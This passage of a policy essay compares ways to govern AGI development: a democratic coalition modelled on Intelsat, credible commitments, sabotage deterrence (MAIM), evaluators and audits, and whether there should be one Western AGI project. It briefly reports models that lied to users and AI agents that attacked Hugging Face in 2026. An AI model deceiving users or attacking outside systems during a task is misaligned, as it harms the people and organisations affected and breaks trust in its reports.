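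The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, a condition the draft treaty leaves out. The United States would then need the support of five partners, however many shares carried votes, and any four partners could block a decision. This condition protects the partners much more than their 15% of the votes does. A rule like Intelsat's, which required a fixed number of votes beyond the American ones, could also help.

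Without the second condition, the partners would be weak even in their best case, where every share carried a vote. Blocking a major decision would take more than 33% of the votes. The United States could block anything by itself, but the eight founders together have only 15%, so they would need help from countries that had bought or received shares.

The reserved shares would give poorer countries little influence even if they carried votes. Half of them would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country took part, India would receive the most, at about 0.9% of the project. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1% of the investment, so no country would get one from reserved shares alone. New Zealand might not get a seat either, although it is a founder. If the eight partners divided their 15% by the size of their economies, New Zealand would have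 about 0.2%.

### Whether a coalition would resist autocracy

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) gives a simple model of why several democracies are safer than one. It assumes that at any given time a democratic leader has a 20% chance of being authoritarian or malevolent. If one leader controls the AGI, there is a 20% chance of an attempt to make the project autocratic. If four countries would have to cooperate in the attempt, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

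Multiplying the chances is valid only if leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another. But an economic crisis or a popular movement can affect many democracies at once. Suppose each leader's chance is usually 15% but rises to 65% in one period out of ten. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all four are authoritarian is about 1.8%, eleven times as high as it would be if they were independent. One reader of the note made a similar point and urged designers to prepare for failures that happen together. Even so, 1.8% is far below the 20% chance for a single leader.

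The larger difficulty is how many countries would have to cooperate. The model works for major decisions if six founders must agree to them, but not for ordinary decisions, because the United States can make those alone.

Forethought also argues that the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want autocracy than one picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently has the same 20% chance of being authoritarian, the chance that at least five are is about 2%. But this assumes the nine have equal votes. When one country has 52% of the votes, its leader decides the outcome even if the other eight disagree.

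An authoritarian American president might also ignore the coalition's votes and take over the data centres. If there were a 20% chance of a president who wanted to do this and a 50% chance that the safeguards failed, the risk of a takeover would be 10%. If the safeguards had only a 10% chance of failing, the risk would be 2%. The protection depends less on the number of members than on whether they could stop the largest one.

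The off-switches would help only if the other founders noticed in time and the United States had not already disconnected the switches on its own territory. Splitting the key protects stored weights well, but it protects a model in use less well because the machines need a usable copy to run it. The best safeguard may be the data centres outside the United States. Even if the Americans seized everything on their own soil, they would have only half of the project's computing power, and the other countries could still run the AI if they had the weights.

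The United States might not accept these limits. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, acknowledges that this is true of the off-switches and suggests instead that each founder own part of the chips and be able to destroy only its own share. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but it would leave the country with working data centres after a betrayal.

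A coalition can make autocracy considerably less likely, but mainly by giving its founders a veto and dividing the machines and keys. A treaty that gave the United States 52% control without these safeguards would be close to a national project with foreign investors.

### Delay and leaks

Coalitions are slower than single governments. If members took 60 days to settle a major decision, as Intelsat's rules sometimes allowed, and AI research was running ten times as fast as before, the field would make what used to be about 20 months' worth of progress in that time. This delay would be dangerous with a rival close behind. But if the project had a monopoly, a two-month wait before deploying a new model could be useful for testing. Slowness does the most harm when members need to stop something quickly, which is a good reason to let a few of them order a temporary halt.

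Adding members also gives spies more places to work. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, was a British citizen. If nine countries each kept a full copy of the weights, and a foreign spy agency had an independent 10% chance of stealing each copy, it would have a 61% chance of getting at least one. If each country instead held one part of a key to the weights, and the agency needed six of the nine parts, its chance would be less than one in 15,000, with the same odds for each part. Splitting the key can therefore make a nine-country project harder to steal from than a one-country project with a single complete copy.

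The calculation applies only to stored weights. A researcher who understands an important discovery can pass it on without stealing any of the key, and a team from nine countries is harder to vet than a team from one. In the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one suggestion was to share less technical information than Intelsat did and to require strong security from every company with a contract. A coalition could also slow proliferation because countries with a stake in it would have less reason to develop advanced AI themselves and perhaps publish the weights.

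### A partnership in which allies have no votes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a looser partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. It resembles the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which allies shared the cost and received different levels of access. The partners would begin with a pilot project and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. If it went well, the partnership could gradually absorb the competing projects by getting the newest chips first.

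Taiwan would be a partner, which makes sense given its role in chip production. But the data centres would be in the United States, and the American government would make the final decisions. The allies could give advice or leave, but they would probably not have a vote.

Belfield ranks this partnership above both a private project and a national one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements in an unsettled debate.

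The ranking on misuse seems generous. The allies' threat to leave is powerful while the United States still needs their money, researchers and chips, but leaving would no longer stop the project once it has enough chips for an intelligence explosion. Belfield also expects a rival to fear a surprise attack less, because the Americans would be very unlikely to persuade all their allies to join one in secret. But if the allies have no votes and no off-switches, the Americans might not need their agreement.

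### A "CERN for AI" and a UN project

CERN is the European laboratory where countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. People use "CERN for AI" to mean several things, including joint safety research and joint development of the most advanced models.

Belfield thinks the comparison doesn't hold for advanced models. Rivals can work together on particle physics because it has little military use, whereas advanced AI could change the balance of power. Belfield concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, largely because of the high risk of theft. A laboratory for safety research would be much easier to agree on, since nobody would have to give up their own AGI project, but that also means it would do little to limit the number of developers.

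A project under the United Nations would have the best claim to act for everyone, and China would be more likely to join. But Forethought considers it less feasible than a coalition of democracies. A UN project would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a Security Council veto could paralyse it. A dispute over the veto helped defeat the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. The United States kept the Intelsat talks out of the UN because it feared Soviet delays and did not want every country to have an equal vote.

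The table gives a rough comparison of the four projects.

| Project | Feasibility | Legitimacy | Speed | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Low to moderate | Moderate, as partners vote on major decisions | Quick on most decisions, slower on major ones | Could join, but not as a founder |
| Allied partnership | Moderate | Lower, as allies have no votes | Quick decisions, but years to build up | Excluded, though it might receive test results |
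| CERN-style project for advanced AI | Low | High if members have equal votes | Slow | Hard to include because of theft |
| UN-led project | Very low | Highest | Slowest | Included |

The first two are more feasible because the United States would give up less. It would also gain money and researchers from its partners, as well as a secure supply of chips. If it refused to cooperate, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or other allies could threaten to start a rival project. Carrying out these threats would hurt the allies themselves, especially Japan and South Korea, which rely on American military protection.

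China would have little reason to accept either arrangement today. To join Intelsat for AGI, it would have to stop its most advanced independent work and accept an American majority. If it joined and bought the full 23%, it would have more votes than the other eight founders combined, and China and the United States would together have 75%. Under the draft treaty, the two could make any major decision without the allies. This is another reason to restore the rule that six founders must agree.

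Timing may be the greatest obstacle for all four projects. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, while Intelsat's founders needed only two years for their interim agreement. A fast takeoff could be over in months, so a coalition would have to exist before it began. Yet Forethought expects governments to be most willing to create one when they believe an intelligence explosion is close. It thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology, in which case they would have less reason to share control.

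The plan's author has also become less sure that such a project is desirable. One reason is a growing expectation that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly modest. Another is that companies may solve alignment for commercial reasons. Both would make a monopoly less valuable without removing the risk that someone misuses it.

### The people outside the coalition

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls this arrangement unjust to most of humanity but thinks it may be the only form of international control the United States would accept.

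Its other defence concerns the variety of moral views among the people in charge. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million. Including everyone on Earth would multiply it only by about another 80, so most of the gain comes from the first step. This is a good argument against autocracy, but it is based on the number of people represented rather than the variety of their views. Nine rich allied countries may agree on questions that divide the rest of the world. The argument also doesn't address the view that people have a right to a say in decisions that could determine their future.

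Forethought adds that a global democracy might be more authoritarian than a coalition of democracies. It cites the 24-country survey, putting support for a strong leader or military rule at 64% overall and 31% in the countries most likely to join. But Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports the survey, gives the overall result as the median across all 24 countries, also 31%, rather than 64%. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

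The higher figure probably comes from weighting countries by population, since about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries live in India. That figure might be relevant to a world body that gave each person one vote. The result would be different with one vote per country, since majorities in all but five of the countries rejected autocracy, according to The Independent.

People can also support a strong leader without wanting to abolish elections. Pew Research Center found majorities in every country it surveyed in favour of government by elected representatives, so many people must like both. When asked how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. Support for autocracy had also risen significantly in Germany and South Korea, two of the proposed founders. The survey is therefore weak evidence against including more countries, and much weaker than the practical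 objection that the United States would refuse.

The draft treaty would require members to revisit these questions and agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, but satellites had not given any of them overwhelming power in the meantime. If AGI made research ten times as fast, five years would bring fifty years of progress, and the countries left out would have to bargain with members that might no longer need anything from them.

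## Limiting a leader's power without spreading the technology

A leader far ahead in AI could promise to leave other countries alone and to obey its own courts. If everyone could rely on that promise, one country or company could keep the technology to itself without endangering the rest. But the promise is easy to make, and someone planning to seize power would make it too.

A credible commitment is a promise others can believe because whoever made it either could not break it or would be worse off for doing so. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make one before it gained a decisive advantage. Under a policy they call "restraint", the United States would not use AI to threaten another nation's survival, even if it easily could. They argue that this would serve American interests too, because a rival that expected to lose its independence might go to war first.

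### Four ways to make a promise costly

A government can support a promise with a "costly signal", an action that shows its intentions or changes its incentives because it has a price. There are four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** the government pays only if it breaks the promise. A president who publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose the trust of voters and allies by invading one.
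- **Sunk costs:** the government pays now, whatever it does later. An army that mobilizes in a crisis has spent the money even if it never fights.
- **Installment costs:** the government will go on paying in the future, whatever it does. The upkeep of a military base abroad is an example.
- **Reducible costs:** the government pays now and recovers the money only if it keeps its word. It might leave valuable assets with a third party that returns them for good behaviour.

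Sunk costs and installment costs would probably fail to show that a government is peaceful. An aggressive government would willingly accept them too, because peace would give it time to build the AI it needs to dominate its rivals. It has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a peaceful government does.

The other two kinds are more useful because they punish the betrayal itself. But a damaged reputation is a weak punishment. Voters might not mind if their president broke a promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries could do little to a leader that no longer needed them.

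### A penalty that stops working

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to any such commitment. One is the "power shift" problem, in which AI makes the potential gain so large that the old penalties are small by comparison.

Suppose a government could gain $1 trillion today by dominating a rival, but other countries would respond with sanctions costing it $3 trillion. It does better by keeping a promise not to do so. Now suppose AI gives it a decisive advantage, and the gain rises to $40 trillion because it could dominate the rival permanently and at little risk. The $3 trillion penalty no longer deters it, because in Patell and Guest's model a penalty works only if it is at least as large as the gain. The penalty would have to rise to $40 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. The sanctions might also hurt less than before, since a country with superintelligence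 could make much of what it used to import.

The rival can work this out in advance, so it may distrust the promise even while the penalty is still large enough.

In the "type shift" problem, the leader's aims change. A new president may take office, or the same one may become more ambitious once domination is possible. Suppose the rival would lose $10 trillion in a war now and $100 trillion if the leader dominated it later. Waiting is better only if the chance of domination is below 10%. Even if the rival trusts the current president completely, attacking now is better if it sees a 20% chance that a successor will break the promise not to dominate it.

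The rival may also doubt that the leader will ever gain such an advantage. If the rival puts the chance at 40%, the risk of domination falls from 20% to 8%, and the rival does better to wait. So Patell and Guest think restraint could work under realistic uncertainty, although it would be very hard if everyone knew a decisive advantage was coming. The commitment might also need to last only until the rival catches up.

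Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are more pessimistic. They say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia. Their argument would be decisive if Russia needed certainty, but the rival in the example needs only to believe that the risk is below 10%. A government that values its survival above everything else might accept only a much lower risk.

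### Trying to make betrayal impossible

A "foreclosure guarantee" removes the leader's ability to break its promise. For example, developers could build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to even when the president asks.

Nobody can yet guarantee that all of a leader's AI systems would obey limits on their use. Developers can't make AI reliably refuse prohibited requests, and outsiders would have to check every known system and rule out secret ones. Even if every system obeyed, ordinary research could still produce inventions with military uses, and an AI might help build a successor without the limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass the limits on to the next, but they might then be unable to correct a bad rule. A malicious leader could also use the same method to make other rules permanent.

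A leader could instead offer to delete its most dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why even an honest leader could not prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

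Limits on weapons may be easier to check. An "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, would have to detect an attack even when one side was using deception. A missile that disables itself inside a particular country's airspace would only have to track its own location. But most of the leader's arsenal would need such limits, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody removed them or built other weapons without them.

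### Why the fear of rivals matters

A country might attack a leader that never intended to harm it. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. So a private company's lead could alarm foreign governments as much as a national project would. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such alarm is to cause a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong.

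Nuclear rivals have usually had good reason to wait, because each could strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory would have to be before a first strike was worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With a 10% chance of success, victory would have to be worth 910 to justify the strike. If AI raised the chance to 90%, victory would have to be worth about 12.

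The paper argues that the loser of an AGI race has no comparable way to retaliate. If the winner controls its AGI, it dominates the loser in every field, and if the winner loses control of it, both suffer the disaster. A rival that wants to stop the leader therefore has to act before the race ends.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to keep the peace through a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would watch one another's AI projects and threaten to disrupt any that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. If every state believed these threats, none would make a bid for dominance.

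This would limit a leader without giving anyone else its technology. It would also give more power to states with good spies, hackers and missiles. Small countries would gain little, and citizens would still have no protection from their own government if it used AI against them.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is a clear event, while AI improves gradually. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, China has no obvious moment to act. China may not know what the AI can do or where it is, and the Americans could rebuild a damaged data centre. The threat of sabotage could also fail because carrying it out is so dangerous. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk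 of nuclear war.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly treat the idea as retaliation. A state would sabotage a project to stop it, so the state would not have to wait for an attack or admit responsibility. They suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research. They expect most routes from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also doubt that anyone could easily hide data centres that use so much hardware and give off so much heat.

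That is a good answer for a slow takeoff. But they also report an objection from the researcher David Abecassis, who thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Rivals would then have to act at an earlier, less obvious stage, and might attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

Strengthening the leader's defences can also be destabilising. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less by attacking it. Yet as *Against racing to AGI* points out, if AI projects became very hard to hack, rivals could threaten sabotage only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance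 instead of threatening preventive war. This seems safer than relying on resilience alone, because a leader that only strengthened its defences would look more dangerous to its rivals.

### Giving many states the power to intervene

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 variant of MAIM, would spread the power to intervene among many states. An international agency would gather most advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Member states could shut a site down remotely if a large enough minority, perhaps 30%, voted for it. As a last resort, a state could attack a site by itself, so the agency would build the sites far from population centers to limit deaths.

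With twenty members and a 30% threshold, six members could stop a project. A group that wanted to protect a dangerous project would need at least fifteen members. This would make it hard for a few powerful states to take over the agency and give smaller countries more influence than they would have under ordinary MAIM. But any six members could also stop useful work until they got what they wanted.

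The arrangement would keep the technology in few places, but setting it up could be dangerous. Supporters want countries such as France and Britain to announce under what conditions they would intervene, partly to press others into joining. A leading power might see those announcements as threats and protect its data centres, leaving missiles as the main way to stop it.

### Access for legislatures, courts and auditors

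Threats from other countries do little to help people whose own government has misused AI. They first need someone outside the leader's circle to find out in time.

In the United States, Congress often learns late about operations the president has ordered. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who begins hostilities without Congress's approval must report them to Congress within 48 hours and normally end them within 60 days, but an AI-enabled attack could be over in less than a day. The president must usually tell Congress's intelligence committees about covert operations before they begin, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders, or notify the committees afterwards and explain the delay.

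Patell and Guest suggest setting firm deadlines for these reports and informing more committees. Congress could also require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state, but the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a short attack by machines.

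These changes would give legislators more power over the president. They would help least when the president's own party controlled Congress and did not want to investigate. Secrecy can also defeat them, because the Pentagon can limit its reports on some secret weapons programmes to a few senior members of certain committees and their staff. Patell and Guest propose ending this exception for weapons that come from AI.

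Courts depend less on the majority in Congress, but they usually act only after someone brings a case. A law could require developers to keep tamper-resistant records of the instructions they give their strongest models, so that judges could order them to hand over those records. Even then, a case might take years, so courts would be more useful for punishing a failed plot than for stopping one in progress.

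Auditors could notice problems earlier. Peter Barnett suggests outside audits, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers, and permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspectors can examine how a company uses a model without copying it, so they add much less to proliferation than another developer would. But they would have the power to raise the alarm, which a government could misuse against a company it disliked.

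### Published rules for the AI

Many developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how their AI should behave. A specification could say that the AI must not help anyone overthrow an elected government or attack another country's sovereignty. Outsiders could then test whether the public models follow it.

The rules would not stop a determined leader, who could easily remove the model's safeguards. Patell and Guest would therefore also require the government to change the rules only in public, keep a record whenever anyone removed a safeguard, and let very few people use the resulting model. A leader who wanted an AI without limits would then have to break an established procedure, and the staff who ran that procedure would know.

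Published rules give power to whoever writes them. If a company's chief executive can rewrite them alone, the public learns what the executive wants but gains no control. Requiring a legislature or an independent body to approve changes lets that body block them, but only those it hears about.

### One trainer, many sellers

Another way to divide power is to separate the training of a model from its sale. A single project would train the most advanced base model, test it for catastrophic risks, and do nothing else. More than five competing companies would then adapt the model for particular uses and sell it to the public.

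The trainer could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its AI to lobby politicians. With only one project allowed to train larger models, Western developers would no longer race one another, though they might still race China. The sellers would gain the most power, because they would control the products people use.

But the trainer would still build AI agents for research, partly to test what they can do. Any intelligence explosion would happen inside the one organization with the best models and few outsiders. The ban on other activities would have to cover the project's use of its own AI, and inspectors would have to enforce it.

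If each seller had its own copy of the model's weights, thieves would have more targets. With a 5% chance of theft from each organization, the chance of at least one theft would be 5% with the trainer alone and about 26% with the trainer and five sellers. If the sellers instead used the model on the trainer's computers, theft would be less likely, but the trainer could cut them off. The design therefore works best against economic power and offers much less protection against a trainer willing to break the rules.

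### Restricted release and evaluators in 2026

Developers already limit access to some of their most dangerous AI. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so trusted defenders get a head start on attackers.

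Restricted release protects well against proliferation, but it adds to the leader's power. The company decides who can defend themselves first, and its own staff may keep abilities that nobody else has. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the company published a list of who has access and its reasons for each refusal. A second company with similar AI would limit the leader's power further, but it would also be another possible source of leaks.

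Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside experts, called embedded evaluators, into their companies. These evaluators address the part of the problem that restricted release leaves open, because they could check who uses the strongest internal models, how much of the company's research is done by AI, and whether anyone has removed the safeguards.

Evaluators' power over an AI company depends on the terms they work under. If the company can dismiss them or stop them from publishing, they can only advise it. Evaluators who work for the government are safer from the company, but not from a president who wants to use the company's AI. It would be better to have evaluators both inside and outside government, especially if each group could report directly to legislators.

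### What a strong leader could not simply drop

The main objection to these checks is that most are policies, which a leader with enough power could abandon. The table shows how it might do so and what outsiders would still have.

| Check | How a leader could escape it | What outsiders would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Break it | A reason to distrust the leader |
| Published rules | Retrain the AI | A warning, if anyone notices |
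| Reports to legislators | Use an exception or refuse | Control of the budget, while the leader still needs money |
| Embedded evaluators | Dismiss them | The dismissal as a warning |
| Separate sellers | Cut off their access | Copies of earlier models, if they had any |
| Threat of sabotage | Protect or hide data centres | More dangerous threats |
| Chips abroad | Seize or replace them | A chance to destroy the chips first |

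The best answer to the objection is to keep chips abroad, where foreign governments could act without the leader's permission. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could bear this reducible cost indefinitely, because it could use the chips for as long as it kept its promise. The chips would probably also become more valuable as AI did, so the penalty of losing them would not shrink as quickly as a fixed sum of money would.

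The host would gain great power over the leader and might use it to demand unrelated favours. Dividing the chips among several hosts would weaken each host's threat and make it harder for the leader to seize all the chips before anyone could destroy them.

The leader would have to keep a very large share of its chips abroad. Suppose it has ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival and keeps 60% of it abroad. If it lost all the computing power abroad, it would still have four times as much as the rival. It would have to keep 90% abroad for the loss to leave the two equal, and send more abroad whenever it built data centres at home. No American government is likely to agree to that today.

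Hosting a smaller share of the chips could still deter a leader that was unsure of winning, provided the hosts knew when to act. Evaluators and legislators could warn them, and the hosts could agree in advance to cut off the chips if the leader dismissed the evaluators. The leader would then lose computing power as soon as it tried to escape scrutiny, perhaps before its AI was strong enough to make up for the loss. These arrangements would have to be in place before the leader pulled ahead, while it still needed other countries' trust and chips.

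## What analysts who compared the two risks concluded

Few people have weighed the danger of proliferation against the danger of unchecked power, and most of those who have are unsure of their answer. The most detailed comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Davidson and Hadshar wrote for Forethought in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. It considers what would happen if the US government merged all American AGI projects into one, or shut down all but the leading one. "Western" mostly means American, because the paper assumes AGI is so close that only the United States and China could build it in time.

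The analysts' best guess is that centralising AI development would be bad overall because it would concentrate too much power. They are more certain that the question is still open, and they warn that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

### One American project or several

A merger would end the race between American companies. Davidson and Hadshar don't count this as a large benefit, because they think the government could regulate the race instead, and because rivals also push one another to be safer.

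They find the effect on the race with China harder to predict. A merged project could use all the companies' chips, which might lengthen the American lead and let the project pause for longer at the most dangerous moment. But it could also become bureaucratic and lose the new ideas that competition produces. China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If a merger brought American AGI forward by four months and China did nothing, a seven-month lead would grow to eleven months. If China's response brought its own AGI forward by six months, the lead would instead shrink to five.

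Merging AI projects would also have an uncertain effect on security. A single project has fewer systems to break into and more money to protect them, but it is a more tempting target, and spies might attack before its defences were ready. It might also need more staff, any of whom could leak secrets. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a government replacing three laboratories of 100 people each with one project of 1,000. They expect a merger to improve protection against ordinary thieves more than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-protected project and would have a stronger reason to try.

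The effect on power is clearer. Competing companies have to sell their best AI to keep up with one another, while a monopoly could sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. It would also have no rivals that could find hidden loyalties in its AI. And because the president has limited time, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several projects.

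Davidson and Hadshar mention two exceptions. Fierce competition could give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty. A slow merger could also let China catch up with a United States that would otherwise have dominated the world, though they give this possibility little weight.

Their deciding reason is that they have seen no convincing way to keep a merged project within its limits once it became enormously powerful. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if the government can protect one project from spies but not several, or if it fails to regulate competing companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so someone who thinks it is much higher might reach a different conclusion.

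Later events have weakened one of the analysts' premises and strengthened another. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the race between American companies, but in late 2026 the government still relied mostly on voluntary promises. They also feared close ties between a single project and the president, and the task force that now coordinates American AI policy answers directly to him. They point out that either arrangement needs a competent government to work well.

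For this reason, they would rather improve whichever arrangement the country ends up with than campaign for one project or several. They also deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, the government could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would limit the leader's power but give thieves more targets.

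### Whether one bad project outweighs several good ones

In the online discussion, one reader objected that Davidson and Hadshar had missed the main argument for a single project. Every project that builds AGI might produce a misaligned one, and one misaligned AGI could be enough for a catastrophe. The reader therefore wanted as few attempts as possible, with a long pause for safety research after each. If each project had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 14% with three projects and 26% with six.

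Davidson replied that one good project might make the others safe. It could share a reliable alignment method, prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or show other companies how to be both safe and profitable. If one success were enough, three projects that each had a 5% chance of failure would carry an overall risk of about 1 in 8,000, the chance that all three fail. Three projects are therefore either much safer than one or much more dangerous, depending on whether a misaligned AGI can do more damage than aligned ones can prevent.

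The reader doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors. The reader estimated that a shared solution to alignment would have a 75% chance of making a real difference to the risk, compared with 30% for experimental evidence and 20% for a good example. Davidson thought good projects would matter more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

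In 2025 both became more pessimistic about competition, after several companies had released models that lied to users and many customers had used them anyway because the models were more capable. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six, so he favored limited competition rather than spreading AI widely.

The events of 2026 give some support to both Davidson and the reader. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a response Davidson might have hoped for. But as the reader might have feared, it had released a more capable model by November.

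### Whether several projects can keep their secrets

Other objections concerned theft, since a thief who wants powerful AI needs to rob only the least secure project. One reader imagined a thief with a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a merged project. Even if the thief's chance against each of three separate projects fell to 33%, the chance of at least one success would be 70%. The three projects would be as safe as the merged one only if the chance for each fell to about 21%.

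Davidson and Hadshar answered that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. They expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth level of RAND's five-level security scale, and perhaps to the fifth, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

The thief example assumes that all three projects have equally powerful AI. If the least secure project were a year behind, a theft from it would do less damage, but it would also be less able to restrain the leader. This is awkward for people who favor having several projects, because the more evenly matched the projects are, the better they can check one another and the worse a theft from any of them would be.

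Another reader thought the comparison was unfair to a merged project. Such a project might attract more spies in a given year because its AI would be more advanced than a private company's. But if their AI were equally capable, thieves would have the same reason to steal from either, and the merged project would be better protected. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a merger would itself alarm China by showing that the United States put AGI above everything else and meant to dominate. This argument was more persuasive in 2024. American officials now say openly that they want to be first, so a merger might reveal less.

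Several readers expected a merged project to be slow, and one thought this was its greatest advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. It would also be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. Davidson thought this position was reasonable but didn't want bureaucracy to make everyone less competent, because safety research needs competent people too. Another reader feared that President Trump would put someone in charge who didn't understand the dangers or care about them.

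### The case for fewer actors

Bostrom makes only a qualified case for a unipolar order. He thinks the case for stronger policing and global governance gets stronger roughly in proportion to the likelihood of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he does not say whether that case outweighs the danger of tyranny.

The powers he proposes are also fairly narrow. Governments would need to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and prevent conflicts that could devastate civilization, but they would not need control over ordinary politics. He suggests designing a surveillance system so that several independent bodies must approve its use. Building one carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if frightened leaders would otherwise build a worse one during a crisis. Similar reasoning supports planning a government AGI project in advance, though a government that has one ready may also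 be more tempted to use it.

Others go further and argue that a monopoly solves the problem of proliferation. One supporter of this view considers three alternatives and thinks each would fail:

- Defences would have to work against every weapon that a superintelligence could cheaply design. Protection against engineered germs, for example, would do nothing against tiny drones.
- Deterrence works among a few states that want to survive, but not against terrorists or a very large number of armed groups.
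- Controls on materials would fail if future weapons, unlike nuclear ones, needed only ordinary laboratory supplies. Governments would then have to watch every laboratory, which might take more power than controlling the AI.

Someone would therefore have to stop unapproved AI projects, and would need far better AI than anyone else to do it. Even if good defences eventually made wide access safe, a small group would have to keep the technology to itself until then, because nobody can take back a model after releasing its weights.

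This supporter would give more people a say over a few AIs rather than give more people their own AIs. For example, Congress might vote on an AI's priorities. If that failed and one person took control, the supporter expects that future wealth would make it cheap to give everybody a good life, so the main loss would be the end of moral and political progress.

The point about releasing weights is strong, but the reassurance about a single ruler fails if the ruler is cruel or fanatical. The argument also doesn't require a single leader. Its supporter expects the United States and China to work together to keep everyone else out, which would leave two powers able to restrain each other. Someone more worried about concentrated power agreed that some concentration is probably necessary, but thought power could stay dispersed if nobody had a large lead and society built strong defences.

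### A short monopoly held by democracies

In January 2026 Forethought published a note that seems to contradict its earlier verdict. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, sets out the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, in which a coalition made up mainly of democracies would have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time. His goals, in rough order of importance, are that the project is politically feasible, that it has a monopoly, and that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence.

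The two notes are partly compatible because they compare different things. Davidson and Hadshar compare one American project with several. MacAskill compares an international project with an American one, a private one and one under the United Nations. Someone could consistently prefer several American projects to one, and an international coalition to either.

Both notes also treat control by one government as a serious danger. The 2024 note warns about a project close to the American president, and the 2026 plan would give other countries a share of the votes, chips and keys. Both are also tentative. MacAskill thinks it is worth working out the best version of an international project, even if some other arrangement is better, in case political leaders suddenly decide to create one. His note appears in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which comes from a line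 of research that the institute doesn't currently plan to continue.

The analysts still disagree about a monopoly. MacAskill considers it more important than preventing control by one country, while Davidson and Hadshar doubt that its benefits justify the danger. Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to an American monopoly is that a very powerful project could ignore the limits placed on it. The same objection applies to a coalition unless its safeguards against the United States work. And if China stayed outside the coalition, it might speed up in response, as it might after an American merger.

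### The case for more actors

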